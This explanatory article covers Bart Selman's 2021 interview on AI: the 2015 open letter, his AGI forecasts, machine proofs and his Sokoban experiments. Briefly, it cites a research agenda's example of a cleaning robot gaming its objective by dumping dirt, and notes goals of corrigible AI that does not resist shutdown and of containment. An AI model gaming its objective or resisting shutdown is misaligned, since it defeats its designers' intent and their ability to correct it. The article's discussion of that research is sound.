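# Bart Selman's 2021 interview on the promises and perils of artificial intelligence

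## Who is Bart Selman, and what part did Selman play in the 2015 open letter on AI research?

Bart Selman is a Dutch-American computer scientist and a professor at Cornell University. He earned a master's degree in physics at Delft in 1983 and a doctorate in computer science at Toronto in 1991, and he worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before moving to Cornell. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, from 2020 to 2022. On 20 May 2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a long podcast interview with him, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology. The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, asked Selman about good and bad futures with AI, autonomous weapons, competition between countries, and machine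 consciousness.

Most of Selman's research belongs to an older style of AI than the one now in the news. He has worked on knowledge representation, which is how to store what a system knows so that a program can reason with it, and on planning, which is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. He is also known for search methods for logic problems. The standard one is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a long list. Even 100 variables have 2^100 possible settings, far too many to try one by one. WalkSAT, a program that Selman and colleagues developed in the 1990s, starts from a random setting, then repeatedly picks a condition that fails and flips one of its variables. Sometimes it chooses the flip that breaks the fewest other conditions, and sometimes it flips at random, which helps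 it escape dead ends. It often finds solutions quickly, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

Selman came to AI risk from the mainstream of traditional AI research, which makes him a useful source on how opinion in that field changed.

A few terms recur in the interview. A deep network is a many-layered artificial neural network, a large web of simple units whose behaviour comes from data and not from a programmer's rules. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do every cognitive task people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability, although Perry and Selman disagreed about whether it would do so in every respect. Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue its objective in ways that fit human values. Selman worried that a system might become very good at its objective and violate "basic human principles"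 on the way. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The 2008–09 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Selman. AAAI wanted the members to work out which public fears about AI were realistic and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines. The panel had twenty-five participants, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), a large international AI conference where some members presented their conclusions. In 2021 Selman remembered 30 or 40. After months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

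The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described the work of three subgroups. The subgroup on long-term fears was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. Its members still wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was. They also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were improbable.

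A separate subgroup studied nearer-term problems, including privacy, programs that can explain their reasoning, and criminals or hostile governments building malware that learns. The chairs knew of no such malware but thought it wise to start on defences before any appeared. The remaining subgroup considered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly harm and how people are affected when a machine displays feelings it does not have.

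In the interview, Selman recalled a general sense that it was "almost too early" to worry about value alignment, and added that such talk "was premature at the time". His account makes the panel look slightly better than its own report does. He described a view about timing, but the subgroup also made a claim about likelihood and was confident enough in it to recommend spreading it. If the panel had only thought the question premature, it would have had no reason to reassure anyone.

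### What had changed by January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman as a member of the scientific organising committee and a speaker in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The other speakers in that session were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

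In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for that talk, Selman told the audience that the 2008–09 panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. For half a century researchers had written programs for reasoning, search and planning that relied on perceptual input no system could supply. Now that systems were beginning to see and hear, those programs could use that input. He expected the combination of perception, learning, inference and planning to change the field, though his own work on planning may have influenced that view. He also admitted that the advance had surprised people. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had abandoned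 them before computing power and data grew by the several orders of magnitude that the method needed.

Selman saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that self-driving cars need. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them as they run.

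### The letter and the priorities paper

Two documents came out of the Puerto Rico meeting under nearly the same title, and it is easy to run them together.

The 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is short. Its signatories said that AI research was progressing steadily and that its potential benefits were huge. They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cited the 2008–09 panel as a forerunner. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down, which probably helps explain why the letter attracted both academics and company founders.

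*AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue. The magazine's citation record lists ten authors, with Selman fourth after Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich and Horvitz, but according to the editor's note beside the printed letter, these are simply the first ten people who signed, in the order they signed. Cornell's own news service provides better evidence that Selman worked on the text. In *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, Ju (2015) wrote that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes "helped write" the letter, but did not say which parts or how much.

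The long document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), is a research agenda. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of FLI. They credited Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with major input to the first draft and thanked eighteen people by name, including Selman, for feedback. Selman helped to organise the meeting, signed early, commented on the long paper and, according to Cornell, contributed to the short letter. The evidence does not establish that he was a principal author of either.

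Reported signature counts differ. Ju reported nearly 10,000 in August 2015, yet the editor of *AI Magazine* gave nearly 7,000 at press time for the Winter issue, and Russell and colleagues gave over 8,000. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) stood at 11,251 in September 2026.

The agenda has a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half covers economics, law and computer science. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs automation would reach first, and they asked how liability should work if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US traffic deaths but their makers faced 20,000 lawsuits. The computer science research is grouped under four headings, which the long-term half applies to more capable systems.

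| Problem | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did we build the system right? | Prove mathematically that software meets its specification, as engineers did for the seL4 operating-system kernel | Verify a system that repeatedly rewrites itself, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious method |
| Validity: did we build the right system? | Stop a vacuum robot from dumping its dirt in order to collect it again | Infer people's values from their behaviour, since nobody can write them all down |
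| Security: can outsiders manipulate it? | Use machine learning to detect intrusions | Build "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour could be harmful |
| Control: can people still correct it? | Manage the handover between an automated car and its driver | Design "corrigible" systems, which do not try to avoid shutdown or changes to their goals |

Validity is the heading closest to what Selman discussed in 2021. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still go wrong because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may misstate what people wanted. For example, a robot required to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy ψ by emptying its container on the floor and starting again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. More proof does not help here, because nobody has a formal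 definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

Russell and colleagues argued that the long-term half of the research was worth doing even though AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks might be far off. They compared it to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense if the chance of fire is non-negligible. They added that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. The insurance argument seems sound about the risk, but it doesn't show that early work will be useful later. An insurer has a contract to pay, whereas research done years ahead may turn out to fit the wrong kind of system.

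Musk soon pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and part of it went to a project by Selman and Gomes on whether and when superintelligence might be possible.

### From Berkeley to the statements of 2023

Perry introduced Selman as a co-founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016), the centre's main initial funder, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell led the centre, and Selman was one of seven co-principal investigators and collaborators. Its main subject was value alignment. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) explained this as training systems to understand what a person really wants, so that the systems don't rely only on their initial programming. Selman told Steele (2016), in *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, that "we must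 make sure the robotic systems actually know about human ethics".

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI research, which Selman signed. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that agreement among researchers had grown dramatically in the two years since Puerto Rico, and that people at lunch had found most of the principles obviously reasonable. One principle advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI. Selman accepted it cautiously. He would not predict that the recent pace would continue, since AI had stalled before, but he thought nobody should assume that it would stop. He said of catastrophic risk, "I'm quite certain it's not zero", and thought that even a small probability of so large a harm deserved serious work by some researchers, though not all. He also raised a more immediate danger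 from systems that are less capable than they seem. For example, a pedestrian may expect a self-driving car to brake at the last moment when the car has not detected a person at all.

By the time of the interview, Selman thought that most AI researchers, "maybe not all", regarded safety and alignment as legitimate topics. He gave much of the credit to Russell, Tegmark and FLI, and the rest to the fact that AI systems had begun to work and companies were investing heavily in them. He said that public funders in the United States, Europe and China were paying for safety research, and that even job candidates at Cornell were talking about alignment. These are one well-placed person's impressions, not survey results, and he gave them to an organisation he was praising. Wider acceptance also did not necessarily mean that many people were working on these topics. AAAI was receiving about 10,000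 paper submissions, and Selman had not personally seen one on existential risk, although as president he said he would welcome them.

Selman signed three public statements in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's PDF of the letter lists him third among its prominent signatories, after Yoshua Bengio and Russell. He also signed a letter in which Francesca Rossi, Smith and other current and former AAAI leaders offered what they called a "balanced perspective" and urged AAAI to expand its work on safety, ethics and social effects. The third was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear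 war as a global priority. More recently, AAAI (2025) lists him as a member of another AAAI presidential panel, which surveyed the state of AI research in general. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a panel of 24 researchers, led by Rossi, that covered 17 topics.

Selman's signature on the 2023 pause letter is surprising. He ended the 2021 interview by worrying that people might become so overwhelmed by the risks that they decided not to develop AI's benefits, and in 2017 he had told Conn that AI was "not something we should stop". The positions are compatible, since the 2023 letter called for a halt only to the largest training runs and said explicitly that other AI development should continue. Still, a temporary halt is a much stronger demand than anything in the 2015 letter, and goes well beyond the safeguards Selman had proposed in Puerto Rico.

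## When did Selman expect human-level AI, and what did Selman think superintelligence would be like?

Selman told Perry in the interview that AGI was "more 20, 25 years away", which means 2041 to 2046. The summary of his 2015 grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023), had earlier put human-level AI one or two decades away and presented this as the general consensus of AI researchers. Selman also told Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, that machines would still be "very much lacking in understanding" in ten years but would probably have a young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty.

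| Year | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human-level AI in one or two decades (given as the field's consensus) | 2025–2035 |
| 2018 | Machines still lack understanding in ten years | 2028 |
| 2018 | Machines have a young adult's knowledge in 20 to 30 years | 2038–2048 |
| 2021 | AI starts to help with government in five to ten years | 2026–2031 |
| 2021 | AI changes the workforce significantly over five to 15 years | 2026–2036 |
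| 2021 | AGI in 20 to 25 years | 2041–2046 |

The 2015 forecast had an easier target than the later ones, since the grant's technical abstract adds the words "on a range of cognitive tasks". The gap of a decade therefore shouldn't be read as one forecast slipping. The consensus may also have been weaker than the summary suggests. Selman told Conn in 2017 that researchers disagreed about when superhuman AI would come and how broad it would be, and grant applicants have some reason to make their subject sound urgent. The 2018 and 2021 estimates are clearly Selman's own, and the middle of the range is about 2043 in both.

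He does not seem to have published a new date since. In autumn 2023 he discussed AGI on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*. In the second part, *177* (AI and You, 2023), he judged where the systems of that time stood on a scale of AGI ability. In *The State of AI*, slides for a panel at the US National Science Foundation, Selman (2024) wrote of "an incredible acceleration of progress" but gave no year for AGI.

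### Why he expected it

Selman thought that AGI and superintelligence were inevitable unless people went extinct first. One of his reasons was that developers would build specialised systems for more and more tasks and then merge them, first two or three at a time and eventually a thousand. Generality would emerge from this "almost inevitably". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the merged system would still cover only the tasks its parts were built for, while AGI must also handle tasks that nobody planned for. The general-purpose systems of the 2020s also came mostly from training single large networks on very broad data, rather than from merging specialised systems.

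His other reason was that large networks of simple artificial neurons had turned out to work. Before deep learning took off, many people thought such neurons were far too simple to reproduce what real ones do. In the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, Selman had already counted the networks' success as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the idea that AI would come once there was enough computing power. In 2021, the only obstacle he could name was that there might be some aspect of cognition nobody can model, which he thought unlikely.

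The second reason is better because it removes a specific objection that people had taken seriously. But both reasons are consistent with AGI in ten years or in fifty, and Selman admitted that he couldn't be certain. He had learned never to say that deep learning can't do something, because a few years later it could. But the gaps in his own puzzle-solving network's knowledge might take two years to fill, or twenty. His estimate of 20 to 25 years looks like a compromise between these two experiences.

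By late 2026 the compromise looked too cautious. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. This is some way from AGI, because the tasks are mostly software and a model that fails half the time is unreliable, but Selman's range does not begin until 2041.

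Selman made a common kind of error. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. AI experts did better than professional-grade forecasters but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Errors in 18-month forecasts may not carry over to a 20-year forecast, but they make it difficult to argue that Selman was too optimistic.

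### The complexity project

Perry asked whether superintelligence would follow AGI within weeks, months or years. Selman gave no figure, although the 2015 grant was for work on this very question. His plan was to use computational complexity, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Three classes of problem matter here:

- P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list is one.
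- NP contains problems where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one may take far longer. Satisfiability and scheduling are examples.
- PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long it takes. Planning is here, and so is chess with a limit on the length of the game.

Each class contains the one before it, and nobody has proved that any of them differ. For a human reader, the practical difference is whether an answer comes with evidence short enough to check. You can check a timetable that a machine finds, but if it finds that White wins from some chess position, there may be no short proof to check, because White needs an answer to every line of play.

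In *Scaling-up AI Systems*, the slides for the project, Selman, Gomes and Williams wrote that machines were moving up this hierarchy and asked whether people would still be able to understand what the machines did. They thought there was hope because of something they had found years earlier. In *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, they had studied satisfiability problems that programs solve much faster than worst-case theory suggests. Their explanation was that a few variables often control all the rest. A "backdoor" is a set of variables that, once set correctly, let a simple, fast procedure find a solution. With a "strong backdoor", the procedure either finds a solution or shows that there is none for every setting of those variables. In one delivery-planning problem with 6,783 variables, a backdoor of 12 was enough. Anyone who knows which 12 has 2^12, or 4,096, combinations to try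 instead of 2^6,783. Finding a small backdoor is hard in general, but a machine that had found one could give it to people as an explanation.

*Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (Konev and Lisitsa, 2014) illustrates this with a small case worked by hand. The task is to write a row of twelve numbers, each +1 or −1, so that the running total always stays between −1 and +1. The same must hold for the running total of every second number, every third number, and so on. Suppose the first number is +1.

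1. Number 2 must be −1, or the first two add up to 2.
2. Number 4 must be +1, or numbers 2 and 4 add up to −2.
3. Number 3 must be −1, or the first four add up to 2.
4. Similar steps force all the others, and the row comes out as + − − + − + + − − + + −.
5. Numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 are now −1, +1, −1 and −1. They add up to −2, which breaks the rule.

Starting with −1 flips every sign and fails in the same way. There are 4,096 possible rows, but the first number alone is a strong backdoor, because the rest follows once you try each of its two values.

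### The Erdős proof and later machine mathematics

In the 1930s, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for any number C, every infinite row of +1s and −1s has some step size along which the total eventually goes beyond C or −C. The twelve-number puzzle settles the smallest case, C = 1. For C = 2, Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, translated the question into satisfiability and gave it to a solver. The solver found a row of 1,160 numbers whose totals all stay between −2 and +2, and a second solver produced a proof that no row of 1,161 numbers has this property.

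Anyone can check the row with some patience. The proof of impossibility took up 13 gigabytes, about the size of Wikipedia. Konev and Lisitsa cut it to 850 megabytes with a better encoding, but that is still about half a billion lines.

Selman and colleagues made this their concrete challenge and conjectured that a version people could follow was likely to exist. The backdoor work gives limited support for that conjecture, because Williams and colleagues had measured backdoors only in problems that have a solution. The Erdős proof shows that no solution exists, so it needs a strong backdoor. Even a small strong backdoor may not help a reader much, because thirty variables have about a billion settings and a full proof must deal with every one.

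Terence Tao later gave a human proof of the whole conjecture, for every C, in *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (2015). *Good Weights for the Erdős Discrepancy Problem* (Frantzikinakis, 2019) calls it "now a theorem". Tao took a different approach, using number theory, after a reader of his blog suggested a link to another conjecture. People can now understand why no infinite row stays within the limit, but Tao's theorem does not explain why the rows run out at exactly 1,161.

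Selman's own work on the problem is a better argument for people and machines working together. In *On the Erdős Discrepancy Problem*, Le Bras, Gomes and Selman (2014) noticed that the solver's rows for C = 2 were nearly multiplicative. For example, the number at position 6 tends to be the product of those at positions 2 and 3. They then limited the solver to fully multiplicative rows that began with a known pattern. For C = 3, an unaided search had needed about nine days to find a row of 13,900 numbers, while the guided search found one of 127,645 in 75 minutes. Le Bras and colleagues added that larger values of C might need an analytical proof, which Tao supplied a year later.

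Machine proofs then became much longer. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) lists one of over 200 terabytes from 2016 and another from 2017 that, at two petabytes, was roughly 150,000 times the size of the first Erdős proof. In the interview, Selman called this kind of mathematics exciting, not threatening. He said a program could produce a billion-step proof in an hour and reach a truth "beyond the human brain", and people could trust it because they had designed the program and knew how it worked.

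The biggest result of 2026 fits only part of that description. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. The length and the mechanical checking are much as Selman imagined. But Claude is a general-purpose model, not a specialised prover, and nobody understands its workings the way Selman understands a satisfiability solver, so trust in the proof comes from the checker. Selman's hope for readable proofs also has some support. A 76,000-line version appeared within days,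 and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) confirmed it. That is still a lot to read, but it is less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

### Would a superintelligence be better at everything?

Perry used "superintelligence" to mean something "vastly more intelligent than the sum of humanity". Selman could imagine that in mathematics, science and problems with many conflicting criteria, but he doubted that any mind would surpass people in every respect. He said that very clever people are impressive on certain subjects but seem "just like regular people" when you have dinner with them.

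Perry replied that a superintelligence could run emulations of perhaps 10,000 human minds inside itself, so its intelligence would include human intelligence and it would dominate in every domain. Selman gave the example of asking it what the United States should do about income inequality. He was not sure that it would have anything superintelligent to say, and he did not expect a superintelligent politician to win every debate.

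If emulation is possible, Perry's argument shows that a superintelligence would be at least as good as people at everything, but not that it would be better, because some tasks have a ceiling. For example, a careful ten-year-old can always draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent. Selman was in effect claiming that politics has a ceiling too. Perry suggested that this might be because people disagree about what a fair distribution of income is, whereas the objective in chess is given.

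Income inequality is a poor test, though, because it raises questions of both fact and values. A superintelligence should be far better than any economist at predicting what a new tax would do to wages and investment. Selman's doubt is reasonable when the question is how much growth to give up for more equality, since the answer depends on values. Winning debates depends on persuasion, and he gave no reason to think that a superintelligence would be ordinary at that. The dinner comparison doesn't support his doubt either, since the cleverest person in the room still has a human brain.

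The AI systems of 2026 are uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This is close to the line Selman drew between mathematics and governance, but it supports his view less than it appears to, because developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof but not for a wise policy. The gap may reflect how people train these systems rather than a limit on what a superintelligence could do. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

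Selman's doubt is hard to reconcile with some of his hopes for AI. He thought that AI could improve policy, because most decisions involve 10 or 20 criteria and people tend to argue about one or two. This hope is consistent with his doubt, since a machine can find the options in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse, and leave voters to choose among them. But he also hoped that AI would sort out moral questions, model everybody's point of view and end by "convincing everybody", even though he said that there was "no superintelligent position" on contested values. A system that could do this would presumably have something useful to say about income inequality. The two views are consistent only if the AI acts as a mediator, explaining people to one another without having better values of its own. Even then, the power to convince everybody would be dangerous if misused,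 and Selman mentioned it only as a benefit.

### Consciousness

Selman also expected advanced AI to be conscious in some sense, for a reason drawn from knowledge representation. An intelligent system has to know what it knows and what it doesn't, and have some idea of what others know, including what they know about it. He thought this self-reflection was connected to consciousness, so a sufficiently complex system could hardly avoid having some. Perry objected that the feeling of being alive might exist without a model of oneself. One can imagine a being aware only of a green wall, with no idea of itself. If so, simple learning algorithms might suffer without any self-model, and people could be running them in huge numbers. This is a good objection, because Selman's argument explains why a system would keep track of its own knowledge but not why doing so would feel like anything. Selman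 granted that the two might be separate, though that would surprise him, and said that his guess that consciousness is a kind of computation "still needs to be demonstrated".

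## What did the Sokoban experiments show about common sense in AI?

Common sense, in AI research, is the everyday background knowledge that people use without noticing it. Selman had complained about its absence before the interview, telling Conn in 2017 that a self-driving car "doesn't even know what driving is". Creighton gave a second example in 2018. AI could recognise footballers kicking a ball around a pitch, but it would probably not recognise someone cycling down a city street in football kit as a footballer. People can do this by combining what they see with what they already know, which is what Selman means by reasoning.

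Claims like these are hard to test because nobody can say exactly what knowing about driving involves. In 2021, Selman gave Perry an easier example to test, from his own research on Sokoban. The puzzle is so simple that one can state precisely what a player ought to know.

### The puzzle

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto goal squares. There are as many goals as boxes, and the player cannot pull. If a box is in the top left corner of a room, the player cannot get to its left to push it right, or above it to push it down, and the walls block the other two directions. The box can never move again, so unless the corner is a goal square, some goal will stay empty and the puzzle cannot be solved. Selman said that people discover this in about their first minute of play.

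Many fatal pushes are much harder to spot, and their effects may appear only hundreds of steps later. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The leading programs relied on elaborate hand-written rules for recognising lost positions.

### Starting with two boxes

In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) wanted a program to learn the structure of a puzzle by itself. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing a system the correct answers. A program pushing boxes at random will practically never solve a hard puzzle, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Programs for chess and Go avoid this problem by playing against copies of themselves, since even a terrible player sometimes beats an equally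 terrible one.

Feng and colleagues instead used a curriculum, a series of training problems that become harder as the learner improves. The program kept the walls of the puzzle but used only two of its boxes and two of its goals, chosen at random. Once its success rate had not improved for five rounds of training, it moved on to three boxes, and so on up to the full puzzle. A fixed pass mark would not have worked, because some of the smaller puzzles are impossible. For example, a random choice may put the only box in one room and the only goal in another.

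Each attempt at a puzzle worked like this:

1. A deep network took in the board and gave every possible push a probability. It also estimated how many pushes remained.
2. A tree search used those numbers to explore possible continuations. It ran 1,600 rounds before each push and spent most of them on the branches that looked best.
3. The program chose a push according to how often the search had visited it, then repeated the process until it solved the puzzle, got stuck or reached a limit on pushes.
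4. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its estimates towards the true distance to the goal. Positions on paths that ended in a loop or a dead end got the worst possible estimate.

The researchers tested their program on six puzzles that none of four modern Sokoban solvers had solved. It solved four, including one with 16 boxes that took 9.1 hours. Even with time limits extended to 24 hours where possible, Sokolution, a leading specialised solver, solved only one of the six, and a general-purpose planner called FF solved none.

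The network learned something that carried over to new positions. The 16-box puzzle has 14,400 ways to choose two boxes and two goals, and about 166 million ways to choose eight of each. Yet the number of starting positions the program needed to try stayed at roughly the same order of magnitude. After training on versions with up to 13 boxes, the network could already solve the full puzzle.

### Choosing what to practise

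The follow-up was Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*. They replaced the fixed order with a rule that finds tasks at the edge of the program's ability. For each practice task the program keeps a running score h, which starts at 0. After an attempt with result s, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for having picked that task is

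r = (s − h)²

and the score changes to αh + (1 − α)s. The number α sets how slowly the score moves. With α = 0.8, a task might go like this:

| Attempt | Result | h before | Reward r | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Success | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Success | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | Success | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 5 | Failure | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

A task the program always fails earns no reward, and the reward for one it always solves shrinks towards zero. The program therefore picks more of the tasks it has just begun to solve. The rule should also bring back tasks the program has forgotten, since a failure when h has reached 0.9 earns a reward of 0.81.

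The test set was 225 puzzles that the four modern solvers had failed to solve in ten minutes each. A baseline that picked its practice tasks at random solved 30. Adding a reward for exploring unfamiliar positions and a network better suited to irregular boards raised this to 72, and the new selection rule raised it to 115. With training on all the hard puzzles together, the program solved 146. When Feng and colleagues added 3,137 easier puzzles as exercises, without their solutions, it solved 179, or 80%.

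To show how far this was beyond ordinary search, they gave other programs shortened versions of a solved puzzle with a 210-step plan. They estimated from the growth in running time that Sokolution, one of those programs, would need 682 days to solve the whole puzzle.

### What Selman said about corners

Selman called this ability "definitely super human" but said the network "never conceptualized the notion of a corner". It learned to avoid a particular corner only if it had seen a box go in there, and otherwise it would push a box in. Selman said his students refused to believe this until they ran the experiment.

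Neither paper reports that experiment in its main text, and the 2020 paper seems to contradict it. Feng and colleagues wrote there that a network can learn the danger of corners from one puzzle and apply it to others, and that their own training could "discover this kind of knowledge efficiently". They gave no measurements for corners either, so both statements are unsupported.

The two may be compatible. In the 2020 experiments, each network trained on a single puzzle, whose walls never moved. It could have learned that each corner was a bad square on that particular map without learning that corners are bad in general. The difference would show only when someone tested the network on a new map.

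The interview and the papers also differ on the length of the solutions. Selman spoke of solving puzzles of 1,500 to 2,000 steps, while the papers report plans of "over two hundred actions" and of several hundred steps, counted in pushes. He may have been counting every step the player takes. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2022) reports that counting every step makes plans three to four times longer, so a plan of 500 pushes would have 1,500 to 2,000 moves. However, he had just used "pushes" as his unit when describing older planners. He may also have been remembering the follow-up's limit of 2,000 pushes per attempt. The published evidence supports hundreds of pushes, which is still far beyond what the other programs managed.

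Selman's phrase "world's best Sokoban solver" is also too strong. Meger (2022), in *XSokoban*, names Festival, a solver from 2020 with many hand-designed components, as the first to solve all 90 puzzles in the classic test set, which includes the 16-box puzzle. The papers compare the program only with other programs, never with people, who designed these puzzles. Selman's argument requires only a very strong program with a beginner's blind spot, but there is better evidence for the program's strength than for its blind spot.

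### How plausible is the blind spot?

The 2020 paper's closest test of Selman's account used eight-box versions of the 16-box puzzle. Feng and colleagues compared positions a few random pushes from the usual start with positions where the boxes were scattered anywhere on the board. The network estimated the distance to the goal very well in the familiar positions and noticeably worse in the scattered ones. This fits Selman's account only loosely, because every test position was solvable, so the test could not show whether the network recognised when a stuck box had made the puzzle unsolvable.

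They also found that as training moved on to puzzles with more boxes, the networks' success rate on puzzles with few boxes fell. They pointed out that a chess grandmaster does not suddenly start losing to beginners. So the networks had not learned the easy puzzles as securely as people learn the basics they build on.

The 2022 paper comes nearer to the point. Feng and colleagues took 2,000 positions from each of three groups of puzzles and checked whether a network preferred the correct move to every move that made the puzzle impossible. They scored its two outputs separately:

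| Output | Training puzzles | New puzzles | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move probabilities | 93% | 81% | 68% |
| Distance estimates | 41% | 38% | 37% |

Guessing would succeed half the time with one fatal alternative and a third of the time with two, so the distance estimates seem to have contained almost no information about dead ends. The obvious reason is that the network learned from another solver's finished plans, which never pass through a position that can't be solved. The test used a different network from the one in Selman's story and covered all dead ends, not only corners, but it does show that a strong program can be poor at detecting when a puzzle has become unsolvable.

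Something similar may explain the corners, though this is an inference the researchers don't make themselves. In the 2021 follow-up, Feng and colleagues trained the network only on successful attempts because adding the failures had made little difference to the results. No successful attempt contains a box stranded in a non-goal corner, so the network would never have learned directly what happens after a box gets stuck there.

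An independent solver called Curry had this same trouble. Its documentation, *Solving Sokoban with curriculum learning* (2021), describes a program that uses the 2020 curriculum but has no neural network. It finds the most similar positions in its past solutions and copies the moves. On one puzzle it solved every smaller version but failed on the full one, however long it ran. A tempting first push made the puzzle unsolvable when two particular boxes were both present, but was harmless if either was missing. The program had solved versions with one of the boxes missing, and it kept copying the push from those solutions. The fix was to make it solve nearly all of a fixed set of positions before going on, so that it could not advance by solving only those where a bad move happened to be harmless.

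The explanation does not fit everything Selman said. His remark that the network had to see a box enter a corner before it would avoid that corner better suits the 2020 network, which trained on failed paths, than one whose failures the researchers threw away. But even the 2020 network got a weak signal from failures, because the search recognised a dead end only when no box could move. If one box was stuck but 15 could still move, the attempt could continue for hundreds of pushes, and nothing identified the corner as the cause.

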